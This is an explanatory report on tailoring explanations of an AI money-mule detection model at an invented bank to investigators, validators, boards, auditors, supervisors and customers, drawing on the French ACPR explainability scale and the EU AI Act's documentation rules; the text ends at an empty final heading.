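# Explaining one AI system to different audiences: technical documentation and explanations for operators

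## What has to be explained, and who asks

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to rank scans by urgency, and insurers use them to set premiums. Many of these systems contain models that developers fitted to past data, and these models consist of thousands or even billions of numbers, with no readable rule. The people who act on a system's output, approve the system, check it or live with its consequences need an account of what it does, and explaining the system means giving them one. The account may be a technical file, a panel on a screen, a paper for the board or a letter to a customer, and an organisation often has to produce all of these for a single system.

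Official bodies do not agree on what makes a system explainable. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. US regulators ask how an AI approach uses its inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks whether people affected by an outcome can understand how the system reached it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, asks how far a person can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. These definitions suit different audiences, so they are not rival theories. A bank examiner might be content with the US definition, while a customer whom the bank has turned down needs the OECD's.

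### One account and a score of 0.86

The following sections use an invented example of a bank that uses a model to look for money mules. Mules pass on the proceeds of fraud. Luxembourg Police's *Money Muling* describes how they receive money from somebody else's account, then transfer it or withdraw it in cash and hand it over, for a commission. Many are young or short of money, and recruiters find them on social media. Mules are attractive to criminals because they make it possible, according to Europol (2022), to move funds quickly across a network of accounts, often in different countries.

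Models of this kind are available to real banks. The innovation arm of India's central bank developed one, MuleHunter.ai, which the bank's governor announced in December 2024. According to the arm's newsletter (RBIH, 2025), the people who operate mule accounts often suspect nothing. In April 2026, a senior Indian finance official urged banks to adopt the tool (Rediff, *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud*, 2026).

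The invented bank's model gives every current account a score between 0 and 1. Its inputs include how old the account is, how many people have paid into it for the first time, how quickly money leaves again, and whether the holder's phone also logs in to other accounts. An account that scores 0.80 or more triggers an alert, which goes to an investigator.

On a Monday morning, one alert shows a score of 0.86 for an account that a student opened four months ago. Over the weekend, six people who had never paid into the account before sent €4,200 in total, and nearly all of the money left within an hour. The account could be a mule's, or the student could be collecting the deposit for a shared house and forwarding it to the landlord. The score can be read as an 86 per cent chance that the student is a mule only if the bank has checked that its scores match the share of accounts that turn out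 to be mules, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it has.

### Five people, five questions

The investigator has this alert on her screen and more waiting. She must decide whether to close it, ask the student about the money, block outgoing payments or report a suspicion to the authorities. She wants to know why the system flagged this account and what she should look into, because a score alone gives her nothing to check. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, uses almost the same case. It argues that a bank officer needs to understand why a customer counts as high-risk before sending a suspicious activity report.

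The validator is a specialist who tests the model and had no part in building it. He has little interest in the student's individual case. He asks whether the method is sound and on which accounts it goes wrong. If the model flags every student who collects a house deposit, he wants to know how often that happens and whether the developers noticed. He then decides whether the model is fit for use, and with what restrictions. Supervisors generally expect validators to be independent of the developers, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found in their review of model risk guidance from five countries.

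A board member will probably never hear of the alert. She asks what the bank gains from the model, what could go badly wrong and who answers for it. She and her colleagues decide whether the bank should run the model, and how many wrongly blocked customers they will accept in return for the fraud it stops. Under many of the same guidelines, directors should understand models well enough to challenge the people who present them, which takes much less understanding than the validator needs.

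Auditors and supervisors usually come later. An auditor checks whether the system and its controls are what the bank says they are. A supervisor is the public authority that oversees the bank. Both ask for proof. They may retrieve the 0.86 alert from the archive and ask which version of the model produced it, what the investigator saw and what she did next. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) lists a record of both human and algorithmic decisions among this audience's needs. The auditor must decide whether to report a weakness, and the supervisor must decide whether to let the bank carry on or to order changes.

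The student, whose card has stopped working, needs to know why the money is unavailable and what to do about it, and must decide whether to send documents, complain or give up. India's central bank has written rules for this situation, which take effect on 1 July 2027. According to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026), a payment bank that holds a customer's money must promptly give the reasons, the way to get the hold removed and the contact details of the officer concerned. The customer has seven calendar days to explain, and the bank must decide within seven days of receiving the explanation. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) lists five other kinds of bank under the same framework, including ordinary commercial banks. The student can do more with the reasons for a hold than with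 an account of how a model reached 0.86. If the bank explains that it is worried about six unfamiliar payments, the student knows to send the tenancy agreement.

### Why one text cannot answer all five

One complete account would not serve all these readers, partly because they want it for different purposes. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to know which rules governed the decision, so that it can work out who pays for the wall. All three explanations can be true, but each is useless to the other two readers. At the bank, the validator wants an error rate for accounts less than six months old, but that rate does not show the investigator which of this student's payments to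 look at.

Readers also differ in what they know. In another of Gilpin and colleagues' examples, a radiologist can use an explanation in terms of visual features, while other physicians need one about interpretation and a developer wants the model's internal weights. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that detail which helps developers may overwhelm end users, while a version simple enough for end users may not satisfy regulators.

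The readers also have very different amounts of time. CERRE gives the example of an alert about possible money laundering, which a human has very little time to evaluate before anyone acts on it. People who test a system, or who investigate or contest a decision afterwards, can study the details for longer.

A single document could meet the needs described so far by starting with a plain page and putting the detail underneath, so that each reader can stop where it suits them. This doesn't work when one reader needs information that must be kept from another. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refused borrower who learns that an income above $3,000 would have brought approval. The explanation is short, clear and useful, but it also reveals the bank's threshold. A lender might accept that. But a bank that told account holders how long money must sit in an account to avoid an alert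 would be teaching money mules how to escape detection. The auditor still needs that information, because without it nobody outside the development team can check whether the rule is sensible.

Secrecy can hide discrimination. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman what income, job tenure and loan size would have brought approval, but deliberately withholds that being a man would also have brought it. Separate explanations are defensible only if someone with access to everything can compare them and confirm that they are all true of the same system.

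### Technical documentation and operator-level explanation

Much of the work falls into two kinds of explanation. Technical documentation is the full written record of how developers designed, built and tested a system, and of its limits. An operator-level explanation covers a single output, so that a person who uses the system's outputs in daily work can decide what to do with it.

| | Technical documentation | Operator-level explanation |
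|---|---|---|
| Reader | People who must assess the system: validators, auditors, supervisors | The investigator |
| Scope | The whole system | One output, such as the score of 0.86 |
| Moment | Developers write it before launch and revise it when the system changes | Software produces it when the alert arrives |
| Length | Long enough for an outsider to judge the system | A few lines |

Technical documentation and explanations for operators depend on each other, but neither can replace the other. Suppose the bank's documentation records that the model often makes mistakes on new student accounts. This warning is of little use if the investigator never sees it. The validator cannot judge the whole system without looking at what the investigator sees on her screen.

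Here, "operator" means the person at the screen, which is also how CERRE uses the word. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses it differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, gives "operator" as a collective name for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Roughly, a provider develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority. The invented bank built its model itself, so it is both a provider and a deployer. Under the Act, the bank is therefore an operator, but the investigator it employs is not.

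When a bank buys its model from another company, that company is the provider. The Act uses "instructions for use" to mean the information a provider gives a deployer, in particular about a system's intended purpose and proper use. Buying a model makes explanation harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said they only partially understood the AI they use, because third parties had supplied it.

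### The vocabulary, and a quarrel over two words

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, while a local explanation describes why it gave one particular output. Technical documentation is mostly global; CERRE likens it to the leaflet that comes with a medicine and lists its dosages and side effects. The investigator needs a local explanation about the student's account.

People can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions they can follow from top to bottom. For models that nobody can read this way, developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. SHAP, one of the methods that British financial firms use most, divides an output into a contribution from each input. For the student, it might attribute most of the score to how quickly the money left and a little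 to the age of the account. A counterfactual explanation, such as the borrower's $3,000, describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. If the money had stayed in the student's account for two days, for example, the score might have been below 0.80.

Because a post-hoc method is a second algorithm describing the first, it can describe the first one wrongly. A faithful explanation matches what the model actually did, whether or not it sounds convincing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. The danger is that an applicant would find this plausible. A faithful explanation also does not mean that the model is sound. Gilpin and colleagues note that a map of the image regions that counted towards a cancer diagnosis may highlight the name of the hospital, which would be a fault in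 the model rather than in the explanation.

Official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. In their BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can be given an explanation of why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how the model works internally. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, associates explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why". The BIS paper acknowledges the clash in a footnote. CERRE stays out of the debate and sorts explanations into global and local instead.

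This difference matters because two suppliers could deliver different things and both say they had kept to the same contract. If a bank's contract demands an "interpretable" model, a supplier who follows the BIS paper would deliver a model that a person can read, such as a small decision tree. A supplier who follows NIST could deliver an opaque model with a note on what each score means for the investigator's work.

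From here on, this report uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as the BIS paper does. A model is interpretable if a person can read its workings directly. It is explainable to the extent that somebody can explain its output to a person, with a post-hoc method if necessary. Explainability is a matter of degree, and the French banking supervisor grades it on four levels. It also depends on who is asking, so the bank's model may be explainable to the validator but much less so to the student.

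## Deciding which explanation each audience needs

The bank now has to decide how deep each explanation should go. The rules give it little help, because most explainability requirements in finance do not distinguish between senior managers, consumers and regulators, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found. Developers built many of the available tools for data scientists, according to *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. A bank that makes no decision is therefore likely to give everybody the same explanations its data scientists use.

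Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) proposed a more deliberate method, a four-level scale, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. They wrote it for the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, after spending a year studying real models with a few institutions that volunteered. It is a non-binding discussion document, and the industry's objections are on record in its written responses.

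### From a list of recipients to an agreement

The procedure begins with the work the model is part of. At the invented bank, the mule model adds alerts to a queue, and a person decides what happens to each account. If the model blocked cards automatically, most of the later answers would change.

The next step is to list everyone who will receive an explanation, along with the decision each of them has to make. Writing down the decisions helps identify recipients who have none. A manager who would like a dashboard of SHAP values but would never act differently because of it can go without one.

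The next step is to rate the risk. Dupont and colleagues base it on the human control that the model replaces, and they rate it separately for each recipient of an explanation. In one of their examples, the freezing of assets, a missed case has very serious consequences. The risk is high for the people who monitor or audit that model, because they must judge whether it does as well as the humans did. It is more moderate for a daily user who carries out the same checks as before.

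The bank chooses the depth and form of the explanation only at this point. Depth is how much detail it gives about the model's inner workings, and form is whether it is a sentence, a chart or a long document. According to Dupont and colleagues, an ideal explanation would be accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible, concise, actionable, robust and reusable. They concede that no explanation can have all these qualities at once, so the bank has to choose which to give up. An investigator with many cases waiting needs a concise explanation she can act on, even if it is incomplete. An auditor would give up concision and actionability for completeness.

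Finally, everyone with a part in governing the model has to agree to the result, and this is where conflicts come out. If the investigators want to see who else logs in from the student's phone, the data protection officer may well object. *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, 2020), a summary of the 26 written replies to the ACPR's proposals, reports another conflict. One respondent pointed out that European data protection law limits how long a bank may keep personal data, but the bank needs the logs and data behind individual decisions to explain them later.

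The bank should reach this agreement before anybody builds the model, because the required depth of explanation limits the choice of algorithm. If the board insists on reasons that an investigator can check, and the developers have already chosen a model that yields none, either the board will have to drop its requirement or the developers will have to change the model.

### Four levels of depth

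Level 1, observation, covers how the algorithm works, in technical terms, and what it is for. People can learn this without opening the code, by observing the outputs for different inputs or by reading an information sheet. For the mule model, a level-1 explanation could be that it scores current accounts for signs of mule activity, along with a list of its inputs.

Level 2, justification, explains why the algorithm produces a given result, either in general or in one case. For the student's alert, the reasons might be the six new payers and how quickly the money left. Developers can produce these explanations by simplifying material from the deeper levels, perhaps adding a counterfactual. They can also train a model to give reasons along with its outputs, but no respondent to the ACPR's consultation used such methods. So a bank that wants a level 2 explanation usually has to do some of the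 level 3 work first.

That work is called approximation. Specialists return to the question of how the algorithm works, but now answer it by analysing the model itself. They apply methods such as SHAP, or study the structure of the algorithm, the model and the data. Their answer is often inductive, meaning they infer the general behaviour from many cases. After running SHAP on thousands of old alerts, the bank's developers might report that the speed of outgoing money dominates most scores and the age of the account hardly matters after the first six months.

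Level 4, replication, shows how to prove that the algorithm works correctly. It requires a line-by-line review of the source code, an analysis of all the datasets and an examination of the model's parameters. A commentary from the engineering school Télécom Paris quotes the ACPR as saying that level 4 aims to reproduce the model's behaviour identically, and that fully understanding the inner workings of deep neural networks may be impossible. A validator could therefore reach level 4, the top of the scale, even if nobody fully understands the model.

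A level describes an explanation, not the model being explained. Dupont and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree, one of the most readable kinds of model. Setting out every branch gives a level-4 explanation, while saying only that the model is a decision tree with certain inputs gives a level-1 explanation. Level 1 is enough when the reader does not need the details or must not have them.

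The paper does not quite follow its own rule. Its discussion of audits refers to an algorithm's "maximum explainability level" and advises auditors to concentrate on algorithms to which the organisation has assigned level 3 or 4. This is consistent with the rule if the number means the deepest explanation that any recipient of the model requires, but giving a model a single level is still a habit to avoid. If a bank labelled its mule model "level 3", the label would not show what explanation the investigator or the student should get.

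### Who gets which level

Dupont and colleagues tried the scale on several AI systems that financial firms had already deployed. For a model that raises alerts about assets to freeze, they gave the analyst who reviews the alerts level 1, internal control level 2 and the auditor level 3. For a model that helps compute an institution's solvency margin, they gave the validation team level 4 and the governing bodies that approve the model level 2.

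Their insurance examples show how much the risk matters, since the same person could get a different level of explanation in each. A customer who is offered compensation for a claim gets level 1, because the only risk identified is dissatisfaction. A customer who asks for a quote online gets level 2, because an insurer has a legal duty to inform buyers and could mislead them or discriminate against them.

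The Télécom Paris commentary puts auditors typically at level 4, internal control at levels 2 to 3, and reviewers of money-laundering alerts at levels 1 to 2. But the ACPR's own table puts no auditor above level 3, and only the validators of the solvency model at level 4.

### The condition on the analyst's level 1

The person who handles the alerts gets the shallowest explanation because the job the ACPR's team looked at doesn't require knowing why an alert arrived. At one bank, a rule-based tool flagged payments that might involve somebody on a sanctions list, and a neural network picked out the more sensitive ones and sent them straight to a senior team. An analyst there checks whether the names in the payment match those on the list. The table therefore puts the analyst's risk at none, provided the algorithm has not changed the analyst's method.

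Another bank in the same project used a model to look for suspicious transactions alongside an older rule engine. The model raised an alert only if the rules had flagged nothing about that customer in the previous three months, so the compliance experts had no recent rule match to refer to and no list to consult. They used explanations to decide whether to drop an alert or confirm it. Plain tables of SHAP values quickly proved inadequate, so the bank held workshops with the experts and built a graphical screen based on the same values that was easier to read and act on. The share of alerts that ended in a suspicious activity report doubled after the bank introduced the model, but it is unknown how much the new screen contributed, if anything.

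The investigator with the 0.86 alert is in the same position as these experts. There is no list of mules she could compare the student with. She has to work out whether an unusual pattern has an innocent cause, and she cannot start until she knows what the pattern is. Level 1 would give her only a description of the model and a number, so she needs level 2.

Some respondents to the consultation wanted more than level 1 even for asset freezing. They argued that analysts need local explanations, and therefore level 3, to gain confidence in the model and concentrate on the variables it had singled out. This disagreement may be partly about labels, since level 2 already covers the reasons for a single result. One respondent asked for level 4, citing the risks of non-compliance and discrimination. Those risks are real, but an analyst is the wrong person to deal with them. Reviewing the code line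 by line would not help analysts clear their queue, and the auditor is better placed to look for discrimination.

The condition can also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. Dupont and colleagues warn that people may go along with an algorithm, even when it is wrong, because contradicting it would make them responsible. For example, a sanctions analyst who used to compare every name carefully might now confirm every alert in the urgent queue, although the written procedure has not changed. A bank that relies on level 1 for its analysts should periodically check that they still reject some urgent alerts.

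### Sorting by factors, by job and by knowledge

The ACPR's scale depends mainly on the recipient and the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2023 OSFI, which supervises Canada's banks, and the Global Risk Institute proposed setting the level of explainability by four factors: what needs explaining, the audience, the importance of the use and the complexity of the model.

Asking what needs explaining is also useful, because the validator may want to know about the training data, the choice of 0.80 as the threshold or the treatment of new accounts, and these are separate explanations even if they are equally deep. A respondent to the French consultation similarly said that explaining how developers designed a model matters at least as much as explaining the finished product.

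A model's complexity is harder to use as a criterion, because people need an explanation more when a model is complex but are less likely to get one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that risk-based rules make explainability most relevant for the models that lack it.

The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), offers a way out of this difficulty. It says insurers should be able to explain their systems' outcomes meaningfully, but it has no numbered scale. In the summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it asks insurers to tailor the depth of an explanation to the recipient, with more comprehensive technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. If the desired explanation is not possible, the insurer can choose a simpler model, use the complex one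 only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, or keep the complex one and add safeguards such as human oversight. The ACPR's table has no such fallback, and the mule bank should write one into its procedure. If no method yields reasons that the investigators can use, the bank should change the model before it lowers the level of explanation.

There is disagreement over how much detail supervisors should specify on all this. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations, an industry body, responded to the draft IAIS paper in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), warning that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete.

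Wilson sorts people by occupation, in a table that matches seven groups with their responsibilities and needs. Risk managers, for example, get scenario analysis and stress tests, while loan applicants get simple reasons that they can act on. The table is a useful checklist for making sure that nobody is forgotten, but job titles mean different things in different firms. Wilson lists the validation of flagged transactions among the needs of internal auditors. At the invented bank, the investigator does that validation, and an auditor who did it would have to audit her own work.

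Another approach is to fit explanations to a user's needs, knowledge and goals, an idea Wilson credits to several groups of researchers, among them Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how this differs from sorting people by job. When a model detects cancer on an X-ray, the explanation for an oncologist could be that certain clumps of cells look lighter than their surroundings, which suggests denser tissue. For a patient, the survey proposes comparing the model's labels with those of human experts to show that the two agree. But a patient who is also a doctor would get the explanation meant for experts.

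At the bank, a person's role in the case has to decide what they may see, however much they know. Suppose the flagged account belongs to one of the bank's own investigators. She could read the full alert screen better than almost anybody, but she is also a suspected money mule, and the screen would show her exactly what to avoid next time.

It makes sense to choose an explanation based on both the reader's role and their knowledge. The role determines which decision they have to make and what information they can access, while their knowledge determines the vocabulary and amount of detail. Two directors with the same vote can need different documents if one of them used to be a statistician. Dupont and colleagues make a similar point, writing that the right form depends on the recipients' technical and business proficiency and their motives for asking.

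### Objections to a single scale

The first objection, which the ACPR's own paper makes in a footnote, is that the explanation level is by definition an over-simplification. The level should help an organisation choose a target, but it should not replace a fuller analysis.

Most respondents accepted the definitions, but many could not see how levels 2 and 3 were related, and some would have preferred three levels to four. Respondents saw little value in level 1, which they thought would mainly serve people who are curious about a model but don't really need to understand it. They saw level 4 as closer to an audit trail, or a test of whether the developers had implemented the model correctly, than to an explanation. A few asked why the levels should be ranked at all.

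The criticism of level 1 was too harsh, because that level suits anybody who needs to know that a model is involved and must not learn more. The criticism of the ranking had some merit. The investigator would learn nothing about the student from proof that the code does what its designers specified, so for her level 4 on its own would be worse than level 2. The numbers are best read as names for four kinds of work rather than as marks out of four.

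A single number also doesn't capture differences in quality. Several respondents noted that some methods give very different explanations for nearly identical cases. If two students collect deposits in the same way, and the bank's screen attributes one alert to the new payers and the other to the shared phone, both explanations count as level 2, but an investigator would be right to distrust them. Some respondents also wanted the ACPR to specify the form of explanations, since a sentence in plain French and a list of SHAP values can convey the same information.

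One respondent pointed out that, for asset freezing, the table leaves out the bank's customers, the French financial intelligence unit TRACFIN and the data protection authority CNIL. Télécom Paris adds that judges will not feel bound by the scale's four levels. It also argues that the ACPR underestimates what affected individuals should be told, a dispute that goes well beyond the scale.

One respondent observed that the most convincing explanations tell a story, even if they are less complete or less faithful to the model. So if the bank ends the procedure by simply asking its investigators which screen they like best, they may all agree on one that misleads them.

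### The matrix for the money-mule model

The following matrix shows the result of applying the procedure to the invented bank. It includes two recipients that a first list could easily have missed: the internal control team, which monitors the model from month to month, and the financial intelligence unit, the public body that receives reports of suspicious activity.

| Recipient | Decision | What a poor explanation could cause | Level | Form |
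|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Close the alert, question the student, block payments or report | An honest customer loses access to money, or a mule carries on | 2 | A few reasons on the screen, next to the payments behind them |
| Internal control | Let the model run or call in the developers | Nobody notices a rise in errors | 2 | Monthly figures on alerts, errors and changes in the data |
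| Validator | Approve, restrict or reject the model | The model keeps flagging one group wrongly | 3 | Technical documentation, SHAP results for many accounts, access to code and data |
| Board member | Run the model or not, and accept a number of wrongly blocked customers | The bank accepts a harm that its directors have not understood | 2 | A short paper in plain language |
| Auditor | Report a weakness or not | Controls exist only on paper | 3 | Technical documentation, archived alerts and logs |
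| Supervisor | Let the bank carry on or order changes | A faulty model stays in use | 3, and 4 on request | The auditor's material, with access to the code |
| Financial intelligence unit | Open an inquiry or not | A score takes the place of facts | 1 | The investigator's report on the payments, with a note that a model raised the alert |
| Student | Send documents, complain or give up | The student cannot answer the suspicion | 2, without thresholds | A letter with the reason for the hold and what to send |

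Some of these entries are debatable. The validator gets level 3, although the ACPR gave validators level 4 for the solvency model. An error in that model would distort the bank's whole capital position, whereas here an investigator reviews the score before it affects the customer. A respondent to the French consultation made the same distinction, saying that level 4 could be required for regulatory capital scores but not for every model, and named support for fraud detection as an exception. Since the bank wrote its own code, the validator can still examine it more closely if something looks wrong.

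The ACPR's table gives insurance customers level 1 or 2 but has no row for a customer whose assets a bank has frozen. The student's entry, level 2 without thresholds, is a compromise that lets the student respond to the suspicion but withholds the figures that a real money mule could use.

The matrix applies only while the model's job stays the same. Suppose that a year later, to save time, the bank lets the model block outgoing payments whenever a score passes 0.95, before an investigator has looked at the case. The validator's level should then rise to 4, and the student's letter will have to go out before anyone at the bank has checked whether its reasons make sense.

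## Writing the technical documentation and the instructions for use

In the matrix, the validator, the auditor and the supervisor all get technical documentation, which the bank's developers have to write. The EU AI Act has the fullest legal list of what it should contain. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep technical documentation, Annex IV lists its contents, and Article 13 covers the instructions for use that go to the deployer. All three apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that doesn't include everything a bank would call risky.

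### Whether the mule model is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. The closest entry for a bank is point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The mule model doesn't estimate whether the student would repay a loan, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception.

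The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not count anti-money-laundering systems as fraud detection, but still place them outside point 5(b) as long as their purpose does not include assessing creditworthiness. On this reading, a bank's fraud or money-laundering model is not high-risk unless it is also intended to assess creditworthiness.

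The mule model could be called a fraud-detection or an anti-money-laundering system, since mules launder the proceeds of fraud. The name could matter if the bank later wants to use mule scores in overdraft decisions. According to the draft, a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud stays outside point 5(b) even if its output feeds into a credit assessment. An anti-money-laundering system may become high-risk if the provider links it to credit scoring and intends it for both. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's commentary, notes that classification rests mainly on the purpose the provider has stated in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any promotional material. The bank's developers should therefore say in the first line of the file whether anyone may use the score for credit decisions.

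This result is a little uncomfortable because the same draft counts a bank account among essential private services, and a mule alert can cut the student off from one. The European Commission also gives the example of a tool that flags benefit claims for a public authority to check for fraud. That tool is high-risk, even though a human case handler takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A mule alert can have much the same effect on the student's card, so the two systems differ mainly in where Annex III mentions them.

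The European Commission describes its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

The bank should follow Annex IV for the mule model anyway. The bank's validator needs nearly everything Annex IV lists, and banking supervisors, including those in the US, expect banks to document their models whatever the AI Act requires. If the bank also scores loan applicants with AI, it will have to produce an Annex IV file for that model, and keeping two formats would waste effort.

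### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if providers still lack most of the standards.

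Older systems get a grace period. A bank that puts a credit-scoring model into service in November 2027 does not have to write an Annex IV file for it until the bank significantly changes the model's design. This gives banks a reason not to improve an ageing model when they should. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the grace period for systems meant for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030.

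### What goes into the technical file

The European Commission's *Article 11* text requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It is written for national authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some systems before launch), not for the investigator.

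The European Commission's *Annex IV* starts with a general description of the system, including its purpose, its provider, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, the other software it works with, and the screen that users see. For the mule model, the developers could write that it scores current accounts for signs of mule activity and sends those at 0.80 or above to an investigator, who decides what to do. "Helps fight financial crime" would be too vague to test the model against.

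The developers next describe their design choices, including the model's general logic, what they optimised it for, how much its different parameters matter and what trade-offs they made. They also have to give their reasons and assumptions. For example, anyone can see that the threshold is 0.80, but only the developers know that at 0.70 the model would have caught 90 more mules in the test period and raised 1,500 more alerts than the investigators could read. Documenting this lets a validator challenge the choice of threshold.

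Annex IV calls for "datasheets" describing where the data came from and how they were selected, cleaned and labelled. The bank should spend most of its effort on the labels, because its model learned from accounts that past investigators had marked as mules. If those investigators were too quick to suspect foreign students, the model has learned the same bias.

The testing entries cover the test data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and any potentially discriminatory effects. The responsible people must date and sign the reports. A separate point requires the provider to explain why its performance measures are appropriate, which matters a great deal for rare events. If one account in a thousand belongs to a mule, a model that never raises an alert is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The bank therefore needs at least two other figures: precision, the share of alerts that correctly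 identify mule accounts, and recall, the share of mule accounts that the model catches.

In the entry on human oversight, the provider assesses what people need to supervise the system and interpret its outputs. The explanation on the investigator's screen belongs in this entry. If the bank uses SHAP, the developers should record why they chose it and how they checked that its explanations match what the model did.

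The next part covers the system's limits: how accurate it is overall and for particular groups of people, what could foreseeably go wrong, and how it might harm fundamental rights or discriminate. This part should include the student who collects a house deposit, since the developers can easily foresee her case.

The provider also describes the changes it has planned, such as quarterly retraining, and the relevant changes it makes over the system's life. The rest of Annex IV covers cybersecurity, risk management, the standards applied, the plan for monitoring the system after launch, and a copy of the formal declaration that the system complies with the law. Annex IV does not list the source code, so a supervisor who wants to reach level 4 on the French scale will have to request it separately.

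### What goes into the instructions for use

Article 13 first requires the system itself to be designed so that it is transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. If the investigator's screen shows only a score that nobody can interpret, longer instructions won't fix that design problem.

The instructions for use overlap heavily with the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider gives its contact details, the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and what may affect it, and known situations in which using the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights. The provider also covers planned changes, oversight measures, the hardware required, maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs. Where applicable, it describes how the system can explain its outputs and how to interpret them.

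An authority uses the technical documentation to judge whether the provider's claims are justified, so it needs the evidence. The instructions for use are for deployers, who have to run the system and need to know what to do about each limitation. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the instructions, which lets an authority check one against the other.

Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", so a provider with a poor figure might decide that disclosing it isn't appropriate. But the duty to disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy has no such qualifier. If the provider knows that its model does badly on new accounts, it has to tell the deployer.

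The instructions must also be both concise and complete, which is hard on a single page. A provider can put the purpose, main limits and required actions first, followed by the detail. Legally, the instructions are for the bank as an organisation, so somebody there still has to turn them into a procedure for investigators.

If the bank buys its model, Article 13 entitles it to the instructions for use, which may not contain enough for its validator. When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider, the 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must make available sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out that change. The Act does not give the same entitlement to a bank that buys a mule model for its ordinary purpose, so the bank should write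 these items into the contract before it signs.

### One weakness, written twice

Suppose the mule model does worse on accounts under 90 days old. In the technical file, the developers might write:

> These results are for version 2.3 with a threshold of 0.80. The developers scored all current accounts for January to March 2026, a period they had kept out of training, and compared the alerts with what the bank knew six months later. For accounts under 90 days old, 120 of the 400 alerts were for confirmed mules, a precision of 30% (95% confidence interval 26–35%). The bank knew of 200 mules in this group, so recall was 60%. For older accounts, 960 of the 1,600 alerts were for confirmed mules, a precision of 60%. The bank knew of 1,200 mules in this group, so recall was 80%. The system probably does worse on new accounts because every payer to a new account is a first-time payer. The bank investigates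 few accounts without an alert, so true recall is probably lower than these figures in both groups.

In the instructions, the same weakness becomes:

> About seven in ten alerts on accounts less than 90 days old concern honest customers. Everyone who pays into a new account is new to it, so find out who the payers are before you treat them as a warning sign. Ask the customer about the money before you block anything, unless more money is about to leave the account. A low score does not clear a new account, because the model misses at least four in ten mules.

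The validator can't do much with the second version because it omits how many alerts the figure is based on and how the bank decided that somebody was a mule. The investigator has no use for a confidence interval, but she needs to know that a score just over the threshold means something different on a new account. She would not learn this from the model's overall precision of 54 per cent.

The second version also adds a decision to ask the customer before blocking the account. This protects honest people but may tip off a money mule, so developers shouldn't make the decision on their own. The head of investigations and the bank's lawyers have to agree to the wording, including the exception for money that is about to leave the account.

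The student's account is four months old, so this instruction doesn't apply to the 0.86 alert. The developers chose the 90-day cut-off because investigators need a simple rule, but nothing in the model changes on day 90. The file should therefore also show precision by account age in months, so that the validator can check whether alerts on four-month-old accounts are as precise as those on older accounts.

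### Smaller firms and missing standards

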